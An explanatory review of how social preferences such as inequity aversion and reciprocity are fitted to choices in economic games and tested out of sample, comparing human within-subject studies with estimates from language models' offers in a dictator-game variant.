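# Out-of-sample validation of learned social preferences in AI agents

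## Social preferences, how they are fitted, and four kinds of held-out test

A social preference, or other-regarding preference, is a preference in which what others receive, or how they have acted, affects which outcome an agent chooses. Someone who gives money to a stranger shows one, and so does someone who turns money down because the other side kept too much. Developers can instil such preferences in AI agents by describing them in a prompt, by fine-tuning a language model (training it further on chosen examples), or by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal that may include what others earn. Researchers also use an agent's choices to estimate the preferences it already shows. Out-of-sample validation tests instilled or estimated preferences by using them to predict the agent's choices in situations that were not used to instil or estimate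 them, then comparing those predictions with what the agent chooses.

An agent that behaves fairly in the games its developers used to train or measure it may not behave fairly in another game, because the same preference can produce completely different behaviour under different rules. Developers therefore usually predict behaviour in a new game from an explicit account of what the agent wants, in the form of a utility function. This is a formula that assigns a number to each allocation of payoffs, and the higher the number, the more likely the agent is to choose that allocation.

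### Five games

Most of the research relies on a few small games from experimental economics. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews how people play them.

- *Dictator game.* One player divides a sum between herself and a recipient who has no say. A selfish dictator gives nothing. Human dictators typically give around 20%.
- *Ultimatum game.* A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed amounts; if she rejects, both get nothing. A selfish responder takes any positive offer, yet people often reject low ones, and proposers mostly see this coming, so that responders end up with roughly 40%.
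- *Trust game.* Player A sends some, all or none of his money to player B. The experimenter increases the transfer, and B returns as much as she likes. A selfish B returns nothing, and an A who expects this sends nothing.
- *Public goods game.* Each member of a group divides an endowment between a private account and a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and shares it equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, while each member earns more by holding back.
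- *Sequential prisoner's dilemma.* Two players each cooperate or defect, and the second mover sees the first mover's choice before making her own. Defecting always pays the second mover more, though mutual cooperation leaves both better off than mutual defection.

Experimenters often run these games once only, between anonymous players, so that hope of a later favour cannot explain a generous choice.

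### Utility functions over payoffs

The usual starting point is a model of inequity aversion. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), wrote the utility of player *i*, facing one other player *j*, as

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

Here $x_i$ is the player's own payoff and $x_j$ is the other player's. The expression $\max(\cdot, 0)$ makes a gap count only when it is positive, so at most one of the two penalties applies. The parameter $\alpha_i$ is the penalty for each unit by which the player has less than the other, and $\beta_i$ is the penalty for each unit by which she has more. With *n* players, the formula averages the gaps over the other *n* − 1 players.

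Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, she would throw a dollar away to shrink her lead, which they consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind will give up one dollar to reduce the other's payoff by $1.25.

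If a responder in the ultimatum game accepts an offer of 20 out of 100, she gets 20 and the proposer gets 80. The gap is 60, so her utility is 20 − 60α. If she rejects, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore rejects when 20 − 60α is below 0, or when α exceeds 1/3. The threshold is 1/8 for an offer of 10, 3/4 for 30 and 2 for 40. β does not affect these thresholds because a responder offered less than half is never ahead of the proposer.

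In the dictator game, giving depends on β and not on α. Each unit given away costs the dictator one unit and closes the gap by two, so she gives until the split is equal when β is above 0.5 and gives nothing when β is below it. A researcher who fits the model to ordinary dictator choices therefore has no estimate of α with which to predict ultimatum rejections. This is a failure of identification, meaning that more than one set of parameter values is compatible with the observed choices. This is why researchers use modified dictator games that vary the price of giving and sometimes give the chooser less than the other player.

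The model is most useful for prediction when the rules change. Fehr and Charness describe an ultimatum game with two responders, in which the deal goes through if either accepts, and if both accept, one is chosen at random to receive the offer. Suppose the offer is 3 out of 100 and one responder has α = 2, enough to reject anything below 40 in the ordinary game. She expects her rival to accept. If she rejects, she gets 0 while the proposer gets 97 and the rival gets 3, so her utility is −50α, or −100. If she accepts and wins the draw, her utility is 3 − 47α − 1.5β, or −91 − 1.5β, which is better than −100 for any permitted β. If she accepts and loses the draw, she is no worse off than if she had rejected. So she accepts 3, although her preferences have not changed. An observer who knew α, β and her belief about the rival would have predicted this, but one who had learned only that she turns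 down unfair offers would have expected her to reject.

There is some reason to doubt that α and β stay the same across kinds of game. Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi that covers 297 estimates from 41 articles. In dictator experiments, average α is about 0.27 and average β about 0.39, which is the reverse of the assumption that people mind being behind more than being ahead. In strategic games, where players are more likely to see each other as opponents, average α is about 0.73 and average β about 0.21. These averages come from different people in different studies, so they do not show that any one person's parameters change, but they are a reason to check an estimate from one kind of game before using it in another.

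Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), doubted that people dislike gaps as such. In their two-player model, player B's utility is a weighted sum of the two payoffs:

$$U_B = (1 - w)\,\pi_B + w\,\pi_A$$

The weight *w* on A's payoff equals ρ when B is ahead and σ when B is behind, and it falls by an amount θ if A has misbehaved. Inequity aversion is the special case in which σ is negative and ρ positive. Charness and Rabin favoured what they call social-welfare preferences, with both weights positive and ρ the larger. For any number of players they write the same idea as

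$$V_i = (1 - \mu)\,\pi_i + \mu\,[\,\delta \cdot \text{lowest payoff} + (1 - \delta) \cdot \text{total payoff}\,]$$

where μ (their own symbol is λ, which here stands for choice noise) says how much the player cares about the common good and δ how far that concern goes to the worst-off player.

The two models predict different behavior in simple choices. In one such choice, B picks between 400 for each player and 750 for A with 375 for herself. An inequity-averse B would never take the unequal option, because it gives her less money and puts her behind A, but about half of the subjects took it. A player with purely social-welfare preferences would never reject an ultimatum offer, because rejection leaves both players poorer, so the social-welfare model needs its reciprocity term to explain rejections.

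Psychologists mostly measure something coarser, social value orientation (SVO), which describes how an agent divides reward between itself and others. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, do it with six sliders, each offering a range of allocations between self and other. The score is an angle:

$$\text{SVO}^\circ = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{A}_o - 50}{\bar{A}_s - 50}\right)$$

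where $\bar{A}_s$ is the average amount the person assigned to herself and $\bar{A}_o$ the average she assigned to the other. Someone who averages 85 for herself and 50 for the other scores 0°. Angles above 57.15° count as altruistic, those from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, those from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive. The price of a single number is that different motives can share it. A prosocial person who wants equal payoffs scores 37.48°, and one who wants the largest joint payoff can score anywhere from 37.09° to 52.91°. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to separate the two. Fehr and Charness leave SVO measures out of their review of distributional preferences because they cannot identify inequality aversion.

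### Reciprocity

Apart from θ, all of these functions depend only on the final payoffs. Reciprocity is a preference that depends on how the other player has acted. The clean way to detect it is to keep the available outcomes fixed and change what happened before. Charness and Rabin did this by having B choose between (400, 400) and (750, 375), with A's payoff listed first. When A had no say, 48% of subjects in Barcelona and 50% in Berkeley gave up 25 units to help A. When A had first turned down 550 each to give B this choice, the shares fell to 7% and 18%. B's options were identical in both cases, so no utility function over outcomes alone can explain the drop.

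Another method replaces the first mover with a random device. In an experiment by Offerman that Fehr and Charness describe, responders retaliated against 83.3% of deliberately hurtful choices and 16.7% of hurtful choices made at random. The samples were small, but the difference was significant. The difference was smaller for helpful choices, and not significant. Responders rewarded 75% of deliberate ones and 50% of random ones.

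The sequential prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of reciprocity on its own, because a second mover can match the first mover's choice without caring about the intention behind it. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 60 each, mutual defection pays 30 each, and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 10. After cooperation, a Fehr–Schmidt second mover compares 60 from cooperating with 90 − 80β from defecting, and cooperates if β exceeds 0.375. After defection, she compares 10 − 80α from cooperating with 30 from defecting, and defects.

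### From choices to parameters

Real choices are never as tidy as these thresholds. The same person, or the same language model, may accept an offer on one occasion and reject it on the next. Researchers therefore add a rule that turns utilities into probabilities, most often the logit rule:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{U_A/\lambda}}{e^{U_A/\lambda} + e^{U_B/\lambda}}$$

The parameter λ measures choice noise, or how loosely choices follow utility. In the earlier offer of 20 out of 100, a responder with α = 0.5 gets a utility of −10 from accepting and 0 from rejecting. She rejects 99% of the time with λ = 2, about 73% with λ = 10, and about 52% with λ = 100, which is close to chance. Charness and Rabin instead use a precision parameter that is the inverse of λ, while Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, call λ the temperature and write it τ.

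Maximum likelihood fitting then estimates α, β and λ from the observed choices. For each candidate set of values, the researcher computes the probability of every choice in the data and multiplies these probabilities together. The product is the likelihood of those values, and the researcher searches for the set that makes it largest. In practice, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, because a product of hundreds of probabilities is too small to handle.

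How precisely a fit can estimate α depends on the choices in the data. Suppose a nearly noiseless responder rejects an offer of 20 and accepts one of 40. The rejection requires α above 1/3 and the acceptance requires α below 2, and every value in between fits both choices perfectly. For an offer of 30, values below 3/4 predict acceptance and values above it predict rejection. Adding the responder's choice on that offer to the data would narrow the range. Holding it out and predicting it would be a small out-of-sample test, but with a range this wide, success would depend partly on luck.

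The design of a game can also make two motives impossible to tell apart. Stanley and colleagues point out that in a dictator game with a fixed sum, giving to the other player also narrows the gap between the two payoffs, so the data cannot separate altruism from a distaste for inequality. They drew each payoff at random from 1 to 5, which yields 625 possible binary choices, and compared 526 candidate utility functions. Charness and Rabin, who used 29 games, warn that their fitted values still depend on which games they chose. Even with a varied set of choices, different utility functions may fit about equally well.

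### Estimating, training and imitating

Three quite different activities use this machinery, and it is easy to read a result about one as a result about another.

In estimation, the researcher collects an agent's choices without changing the agent, fits parameters to those choices and, ideally, predicts further choices by the same agent. Estimation succeeds if the predictions match the agent's later behaviour, whether or not the agent resembles a human.

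In training toward a chosen utility function, the developer picks the preferences and tries to build an agent that has them. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took social value orientation as their target. Their agents maximise

$$U_i = r_i - w\,|\,\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(\vec{R})\,|$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward from the environment, $\theta(\vec{R})$ is the angle formed by the average reward of the others and its own, $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ is the angle the designers want, and *w* sets how much a departure from it costs. (This θ has nothing to do with Charness and Rabin's reciprocity parameter.) Other targets are possible, among them homo moralis, an agent that gives weight κ to the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does. Here the right answer is known in advance, and a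 held-out test compares the agent's behaviour with what the target function prescribes in a new setting. An agent can pass while behaving like no human population.

Agents tuned to imitate people are judged against human data. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) adjust a language model's instructions until its simulated answers match those of human subjects, then test whether the match holds in other settings. One of their methods searches for the best mixture of differently instructed agents. The mixture can reproduce the distribution of human choices very well even if no human, and no single agent in it, has the average preference. We also cannot infer from a good match what the model would do without the instructions.

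### Four kinds of held-out test

A held-out test evaluates a fitted model on data that was not used to fit it. Such tests range from very easy to very hard, depending on how the test data differs from the fitting data.

*New payoffs in the same game.* The amounts change while the rules and roles stay the same. This tests the shape of the utility function and the choice rule, and moderate changes are a much easier test than large ones. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the Fehr–Schmidt threshold for α unchanged, because all utilities grow tenfold, but it changes the choice probabilities under a logit rule with a fixed λ. The responder with α = 0.5 and λ = 10 who rejected 20 out of 100 about 73% of the time should reject 200 out of 1,000 almost always. If she does not, the noise parameter λ has failed to carry over, even though α may be fine.

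*New players or partners.* Researchers can predict the choices of decision-makers whose data they did not use for fitting, which tests whether the parameters describe a population or only the sample. They can also put a trained agent among co-players it has not met. The agent's preferences stay the same while its co-players' behaviour changes, so a policy that worked with familiar partners may fail. In games that mix common and conflicting interests, such a failure means a missed chance to cooperate, as *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) notes.

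*A new game.* Cross-game transfer means using parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in a game with different rules about who moves, in what order, with what information, and with what power over the other's payoff. It is the most direct test of whether the parameters describe a preference rather than a habit tied to one task. However, choices in the new game may also depend on beliefs. A first mover in a trust game may send money because she values the other's payoff or because she expects a return, and Charness and Rabin could not reach sharp conclusions about their first movers' motives for this reason. When a prediction about first movers fails, the assumed beliefs may be wrong rather than α or β. Second movers provide a cleaner test because they already know what the other player has done.

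A test in *a new domain* uses a different kind of setting. For instance, parameters fitted to money-splitting games might have to predict behaviour in a simulated orchard or the allocation of a scarce public resource. Someone must decide what counts as a payoff there and whom the agent compares itself with. Fehr and Schmidt can treat an equal split as the fair outcome in the laboratory because subjects enter as equals and receive their roles at random. In other settings, they say, the reference group and reference outcome have to be studied empirically. There may even be no one for the agent to compare itself with. Laboratory "workers" respond to higher wages with more effort, but field experiments find a much smaller response. Fehr and Charness think one reason may be that a real employer is often an organisation, so the well-paid worker has no particular person to be ahead of. If so, a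 worker could have the same β in both settings and still behave differently.

The most common check in machine learning is a random split, in which the researcher shuffles one dataset, fits the model on one part and tests it on the rest. If the same players and payoffs appear in both parts, this mainly shows that the model did not overfit to noise. The split tests predictions for new payoffs only if the researcher keeps whole sets of payoffs out of the fitting, and for new players only if she keeps out all the data from some players. Splitting the data from one game cannot test the model on a different game or domain.

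Manning and Horton give an example of how badly this can mislead. Suppose people in a $20 dictator game offer between $6 and $9. A language model told to choose random numbers between 6 and 9 will match those offers, including the held-out ones in any random split. That instruction makes no sense in a $5 dictator game. An instruction such as "You are self-interested but fair" might fit the original offers equally well and has at least a chance of working with $5. A random split cannot distinguish the two instructions, because both halves of the data came from the same process. It also doesn't test new payoffs here, since every offer concerned the same $20.

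### Measures of success

The simplest measure is mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between predicted and observed choice shares. If a model predicts that responders reject offers of 10, 20 and 30 in 70%, 40% and 10% of cases, and they actually reject 60%, 50% and 10%, the gaps are 10, 10 and 0 points and the MAE is 6.7 points. MAE is easy to interpret, but because it compares only shares, it can miss differences between individuals. For example, a group in which half the members always reject and half always accept has the same rejection rate as a group in which every member rejects half the time.

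Log-likelihood scores each choice separately, adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the choices agents actually made. Values closer to zero are better, but they mean little without a baseline. For 903 choices by second movers and dictators, Charness and Rabin report −593.4 for a purely self-interested model and −527.7 for a model with ρ and σ, with nearly all of the gain coming from ρ. Adding reciprocity raises the score to −523.1. Pure guessing would score about −626. The (geometric) average probability per choice is 0.50 for guessing, 0.52 for self-interest and 0.56 for the full model. The improvement over self-interest is statistically solid but small for predicting a single choice. The model also gives everyone the same preferences, which limits how well it can do. These figures measure fit, because the parameters were estimated from the same 903 choices.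 A held-out test would fix the parameters and score new choices, where an unnecessary parameter can make the result worse.

Parameter recovery tests whether the estimation method returns the values built into an agent or its training data. Stanley and colleagues ran this check in simulation before studying human subjects. They found that their method recovered known preferences and that its estimates converged on a simulated chooser's true values as observations accumulated. If recovery fails, the parameters are meaningless even if the model predicts well. Success shows only that the method works for agents that follow the assumed utility function. A simulated chooser does so by construction, but the held-out test has to check whether a person or a language model does.

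## The human benchmark: do people's fitted preferences predict their play in other games?

It makes little sense to require an AI agent to be more consistent than people are. Experimental economists have a rough idea of how consistent people are from fitting preferences to a person's choices in one game and using them to predict the same person's choices in another. How well this works depends on whether they are predicting the behavior of a group or an individual, and on how many choices they used to fit the preferences.

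### Four games, one set of people

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) had 72 people play an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game. Each person played each game once and made the decisions for every role. Nobody learned any results until the end, when the experimenters paid people for one randomly drawn game.

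Each subject's α came from their choices as responder in the ultimatum game, where they decided whether to accept or reject each whole-pound offer out of £20. Someone who rejects £5 and accepts £6 should be indifferent at about £5.50, which puts their α at about 0.61.

The modified dictator game provided the estimate of β. Subjects chose 21 times between keeping the whole £20 and an equal split that rose from nothing each to £20 each. Keeping everything is worth 20 − 20β to a subject, and an equal split is worth the amount she receives. A subject who first prefers the equal split at £11 each is indifferent at about £10.50, so her β is about 0.48.

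Eleven of the 72 people (about 15%) switched back and forth in one of these lists, so they had no single indifference point. Blanco and colleagues dropped them after checking that including rough estimates for them did not change which results were significant. Among the other 61, α and β were practically uncorrelated (−0.03), and 23 people had a β larger than their α, which Fehr and Schmidt had assumed does not happen.

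The fitted parameters were then used to derive how people should play in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid £14 each, mutual defection paid £10 each, and a lone defector got £17 while the cooperator got £7. A second mover should therefore defect after the first mover cooperates if her β is below 0.3. The threshold is the same in the public goods game, where a player who contributes £1 less than her partner gains 30p and moves £1 ahead. In the ultimatum game, a proposer with β above 0.5 should offer half, regardless of how she expects the responder to react.

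In the prisoner's dilemma, a first mover's choice depends on what they expect the second mover to do. Blanco and colleagues first assumed that first movers know the distribution of β. First movers would then expect 41 of 61 second movers to return cooperation, and should cooperate if their own α is below 0.52.

### Right shares, wrong people

The table compares these predictions with what people did. The percentages are calculated from the counts Blanco and colleagues report. The first row leaves out two people who offered more than half.

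| Decision | Who should make it | Predicted share | Observed share | Rate among those who should | Rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half (ultimatum game) | β above 0.5 | 56% | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| Contribute nothing (public goods game) | β below 0.3 | 33% | 28% | 35% | 24% |
| Cooperate as first mover | α below 0.52 | 49% | 34% | 33% | 35% |
| Defect after the other cooperated | β below 0.3 | 33% | 62% | 80% | 54% |

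In the first three rows, the predicted and observed shares do not differ significantly, so the model passes at the group level. The last two columns look much worse for the model. Of the 20 people the model predicted would contribute nothing to the public good, 13 contributed something. First movers with a low α cooperated no more often than those with a high α. The last two columns do not differ significantly in any of these three rows.

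A comparison of group shares cannot detect this kind of failure. Randomly shuffling the β scores among the 61 people would leave the predicted shares unchanged, even though nearly every score would then belong to the wrong person.

The bottom row shows the reverse. The model underestimates defection by almost 30 percentage points, yet people with a higher β did cooperate more often (the correlation was 0.34 and clearly significant). A model that predicted every individual perfectly would also predict the group correctly, but an imperfect model can do well on either one and badly on the other.

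Even the group-level success somewhat overstates how well the model predicts behavior. The 15-point gap in the first-mover row counts as a pass partly because 61 people are too few to rule out chance. The model also allows a wide range of choices, depending on what people expect of others. People with β below 0.5 may offer half or less, and people with β above 0.3 may contribute any amount. If everyone had known the true distribution of preferences, the model implies that all proposers should have offered half and nobody should have contributed to the public good, but 44 people did contribute.

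Blanco and colleagues also fitted a single α and β to everyone's choices across all the games. They estimated α at 0.91 and β at 0.38, close to the averages of 0.85 and 0.315 in the distributions that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen. This match doesn't show that the model predicts choices well, because the estimated choice noise λ was 13.16. With that much noise, an option that is better by £5 of utility attracts only 59% of choices in a two-way decision. Much of the noise may come from differences between people, which a model with one set of parameters can only treat as noise.

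### Many choices, three types

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, collected far more data on each person. In February 2010, 200 students in Zurich each made 117 choices between two allocations. Thirty-nine of these choices were dictator games, in which the price of changing the other player's payoff varied. The chooser was ahead of the other player in some games and behind in others, and in some her choice determined which.

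The remaining 78 choices came from reciprocity games, which added an earlier move by the other player to the same dictator games. In one example, the other player could have imposed an allocation of 550 for the chooser and 530 for himself. Instead, he let her choose either 1,050 for her and 270 for him or 690 for her and 390 for him. Both options leave her better off and him worse off, so his move was kind, and she can reward it by giving up 360 to raise his payoff by 120. Comparing her choice with the one she makes in the plain dictator game isolates reciprocity, as in Charness and Rabin's design. In 39 of the 78 games, the first move was unkind instead.

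Bruhin and colleagues then estimated four weights on the other player's payoff. Two apply when the chooser is behind or ahead, like Charness and Rabin's σ and ρ, and two add the effect of kind or unkind treatment. They estimated these weights for the whole sample, for each person separately, and for a small number of types. For the types, they used a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population consists of, say, three types, each with its own weights and choice noise. The researchers set the number of types and estimated each type's weights and population share from the data, using the values that make all the observed choices most likely. The fitted model then gives the probability that each person belongs to each type.

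Three types gave the clearest sorting of people:

- *Strong altruists*, roughly 40% of the sample, would pay 86 cents to give the other player a dollar when ahead, and 19 cents when behind. They also reciprocated to a moderate degree.
- *Moderate altruists*, roughly 50%, would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. They did not reward kindness, but they punished unkindness a little.
- *Behindness-averse* people, roughly 10%, would pay to reduce the other player's payoff when behind and were otherwise selfish.

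No purely selfish type appeared, and simulations indicated that the method would have found one if it existed. The average person in the sample would pay 33 cents to give someone else a dollar when ahead, but none of the three types resembles that person. In a model of the average person, paying to hurt someone who is ahead can only be a random mistake, but one subject in ten does it systematically.

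In May, 174 of the students returned and repeated all 117 choices. Both the preferences of the three types and the assignment of people to them were stable over the three months. Models with two or four types were not stable in this way, so the finding depends on using three types.

In May the subjects also played ten new trust games as second movers, with different costs of returning money, and two games where they could reward or punish what another player had done. Bruhin and colleagues predicted these choices for 160 people from the preferences fitted to the dictator and reciprocity games. Predictions based on each person's type were much better than those based on demographics and personality scores. They were also almost as good as predictions based on each person's own estimates, even though the types need only 12 preference parameters and the individual estimates need 640. The extra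 parameters evidently captured little that carried over to other games. However, these comparisons are relative, so both sets of predictions could still miss a good deal of behaviour.

Most of the differences between types were in the predicted direction. Strong altruists rewarded fair behaviour more than moderate altruists did, while behindness-averse people did not reward it at all and punished unfair behaviour the most. But behindness-averse people also returned money in the trust games when the cost was moderate, which the model implies they should never do. So even the better of the two human studies contains a clear failure of cross-game transfer, in a group that the fitted choices had identified with little ambiguity.

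The type shares may also be specific to students. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study by Kerschbamer and Muller of 3,500 people in a German internet panel. About two thirds of them disliked both being ahead and being behind, a type that did not appear in Zurich.

### Too few motives in the model

Blanco and colleagues mainly blame the model for the poor individual predictions in the four-game study. They think inequality aversion fits many games because it can stand in for several motives, and that these motives are only weakly correlated within a person. The β from the modified dictator game measures how someone feels about being ahead of a passive stranger. Ultimatum offers and public goods contributions seem to depend more on reciprocity and on whether people expect it from others.

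Cooperation by second movers correlates with ultimatum offers at 0.49, with cooperation by first movers at 0.43 and with contributions at 0.41. β correlates with offers and contributions at only 0.13. People were therefore consistent in ways the model does not capture. About a third of them were cooperative in all four decisions (nine people) or in none (eleven). Blanco and colleagues suggest that a person may need one β for when the other side is passive and another for when it can respond.

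Stanley and colleagues object instead that the utility functions in standard models leave out terms. If a function has no separate term for altruism, they argue, concern for others shows up as inequality aversion. Of their 526 candidate functions, the one that best describes people's choices has seven parameters. In that function, most people put a reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weigh their own about nine times more. They also mind being ahead more than being behind, the opposite of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. People who had to predict other players' choices at first expected them to mind being behind more, so intuition may be a poor guide here.

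An extra term can change what the parameters mean without changing a single prediction. Blanco and colleagues show this for a concern with total payoff. If a player gets additional utility γ for each unit that either player earns, a two-player Fehr–Schmidt model produces exactly the same choices as one without that concern and with

$$\tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha - \gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}, \qquad \tilde\beta = \frac{\beta + \gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}$$

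For example, someone with α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 ranks every pair of allocations just as someone with α = β = 1/3 and no concern for the total. No amount of two-player data can tell them apart, so adding γ could not have fixed the failed predictions. The equivalence holds only while utility is linear in the payoffs. Stanley and colleagues find that sensitivity to others' payoffs and to gaps grows more than proportionally with their size. This curvature allows them to estimate altruism separately, but the estimate depends on having the right curve. Their data also come only from binary dictator games. The randomized payoffs cover that game thoroughly, but they can't show whether the seven parameters would predict rejections in an ultimatum game.

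### Noise, beliefs and the form of the question

The model may also be sound and the measurements poor. Blanco and colleagues took α from one list of choices and β from another, on one occasion. Measurement error in either parameter would weaken its correlations with behaviour in other games. With only 61 people, the study would also miss a true correlation of 0.2 about two times in three, so its null results do not rule out a modest link between parameters and play.

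Beliefs matter at least as much. Three of the four decisions in the table depend on what a player expects the other to do, and the experiment did not measure these expectations. The exception is the second mover's reply to cooperation, where β did predict individual choices. Blanco and colleagues suspect a consensus effect, in which people expect others to behave as they would themselves. Someone who would return cooperation would then expect it from others and so cooperate as a first mover too, whatever her α. Bruhin and colleagues avoided the problem by predicting the choices of people who were responding to another player's move, which is one likely reason for their better results.

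A person's measured preferences can also depend on how the question is asked. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, studied how people handle risk and delay on behalf of a stranger, which differs from fairness but raises a similar measurement problem. In one version, participants chose whether the stranger would get a lottery or a sure amount, at no cost to themselves. In the "skin in the game" version, they valued the stranger's lottery in money they could have kept. For a lottery with a 50% chance of winning, 60% of participants were classified as more cautious for themselves than for the stranger in the costless version, and 27% as less cautious. In the costly version, the figures were 24% and 45%. Removing selfish participants hardly changed this difference between the versions.

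Agranov and colleagues used a held-out question to compare the two methods. They estimated risk and time preferences from the other questions, then predicted how participants would trade sure money for themselves against a lottery or a delayed payment for the stranger. The estimates from costly questions had significantly lower error. This is evidence in favour of the costly method, but that method had an advantage because the held-out question also set the participant's own money against the stranger's payoff. The parameters described the pooled sample, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method predicts any one of the 267 participants. Participants' caution with their own lotteries also did not predict their caution with the stranger's.

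### Unstable preferences, or preferences that depend on the game

The remaining explanation is that people have no stable social preferences to measure. The Zurich retest is evidence against the strong form of this claim, since the same types reappeared with the same preferences three months later. Andreoni and Miller had earlier found that most people choose consistently across dictator games with different costs of giving. People's preferences seem fairly stable as long as the task stays much the same.

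If someone is generous in a dictator game but stingy in a public goods game, one could say that her altruism is unstable, or that she has no general altruism, only several narrower motives that are each quite stable. Blanco and colleagues say the choice between these descriptions "may be a matter of taste". It makes little difference for prediction, because on either description an estimate from one game is reliable only in games that bring out the same motives, and they see no good way of knowing in advance which games those are. The evidence as a whole points more to missing motives and unmeasured beliefs than to preferences that drift over time. It is unclear how much of the failure was measurement error, because nobody in the four-game study took the same test twice.

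### What to expect of an AI agent

A moderate correlation between games is quite good by human standards. In the four-game study, the strongest correlation between any two decisions was 0.49, and the strongest between an inequality-aversion parameter and behavior in a different game was 0.34. These correlations are calculated across people, so the AI equivalent needs a set of agents with different models, prompts or training. For a single agent, the researcher has to compare predicted and observed choice probabilities instead.

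Preferences are easier to measure reliably in AI agents than in people. A researcher can give a language model the same choice hundreds of times without boredom or memory of earlier answers affecting the results, so she has little reason to estimate each parameter from a single list of choices. She can also repeat the original task before testing a new game, to check whether the estimates are stable. If they aren't, a failed prediction in the new game is very little evidence about whether the preferences transfer.

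A match with average human behaviour is weak evidence about any one agent. An agent tuned to give up 33 cents so that another player gains a dollar would match the Zurich average but behave like none of the three types. Getting the shares right may be enough for someone simulating a market or a survey, and Blanco and colleagues accept that some economists are satisfied with that. But someone who uses a single agent to negotiate on her behalf needs to know what that agent will do.

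## Inequality aversion estimated from language models' choices

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, asked ten language models to divide a pot of money. Most offered the other side close to half, whereas people dividing money in the dictator game typically give about 20%. All ten are open-weight models. Eight have between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and the other two are larger Llama 4 models, so the results may not apply to the biggest commercial systems.

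In this variant of the dictator game, player A offers a share of the pot to player B. If B refuses, B gets nothing and A keeps everything. A selfish player A should therefore offer nothing, whatever she expects B to do. Cook and colleagues varied the size of the pot and used three wordings, in which the model divides the money with the user, plays A against an unnamed B, or advises A. They collected about 120 answers per model.

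| Model | Offer as adviser | Offer to the user | Offer as player A | β (ahead) | α (behind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% | 2.32 | 1.75 |
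| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% | 2.02 | 1.86 |

The offers are fitted values from Cook and colleagues' regressions, for prompts that did not ask for a reason. Cook and colleagues report the logarithms of the parameters and use α for being ahead and β for being behind. The table gives the parameters themselves and swaps the two letters to match Fehr and Schmidt's notation.

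The size of the pot made no meaningful difference, but the wording often did. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 44% as player A and recommended 1% as an adviser. No single β can produce both offers, since they imply values on opposite sides of 0.5. The adviser prompt also includes a reminder that A wants as many points as possible, so the drop may come from that stated goal rather than the change of role. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended giving away half despite the reminder.

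Some of the generosity may not reflect a social preference. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was partly that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. That is a good reason in an ultimatum game, but in this game a refusal would leave A with the whole pot. Gemma 3's explanation for offering nothing also referred to the other player accepting something rather than nothing. These explanations may not describe what produced the offers. But if Phi 4 did treat this as an ultimatum game, the estimate of β counts avoiding rejection as aversion to being ahead.

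### What the offers can identify

With the pot set to 1 and an offer of *p*, the utility function is

$$U(p) = (1-p) - \beta \max(1-2p,\,0) - \alpha \max(2p-1,\,0)$$

Cook and colleagues restrict offers to steps of a tenth of the pot, add a logit choice rule with noise λ, and find the values of α, β and λ that make the observed offers most likely. They could not estimate these values for Gemma 3 because its offers never varied.

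As this model is written, the choices cannot determine all three of its parameters. Compared with an equal split, an offer *p* below half lowers utility by (2β − 1)(½ − *p*), and an offer above half lowers it by (2α + 1)(*p* − ½). The logit rule divides both losses by λ, so the choice probabilities depend only on two ratios, (2β − 1)/λ and (2α + 1)/λ, and different parameter values can give the same ratios. For Mistral v0.3, the reported values are β = 1.81, α = 1.66 and λ = 0.34, but β = 1.16, α = 0.58 and λ = 0.17 predict the same offers. The small standard errors for most models do not help, because they measure how much the estimates vary when the data are resampled, not whether other values would fit equally well.

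α is especially doubtful. A dictator falls behind only by giving away more than half, so the estimate of α depends entirely on how quickly offers become rare above 50%. Cook and colleagues also take the small λ as a sign that inequality aversion explains the choices well, but a λ half as large, or somewhat larger, would fit just as well.

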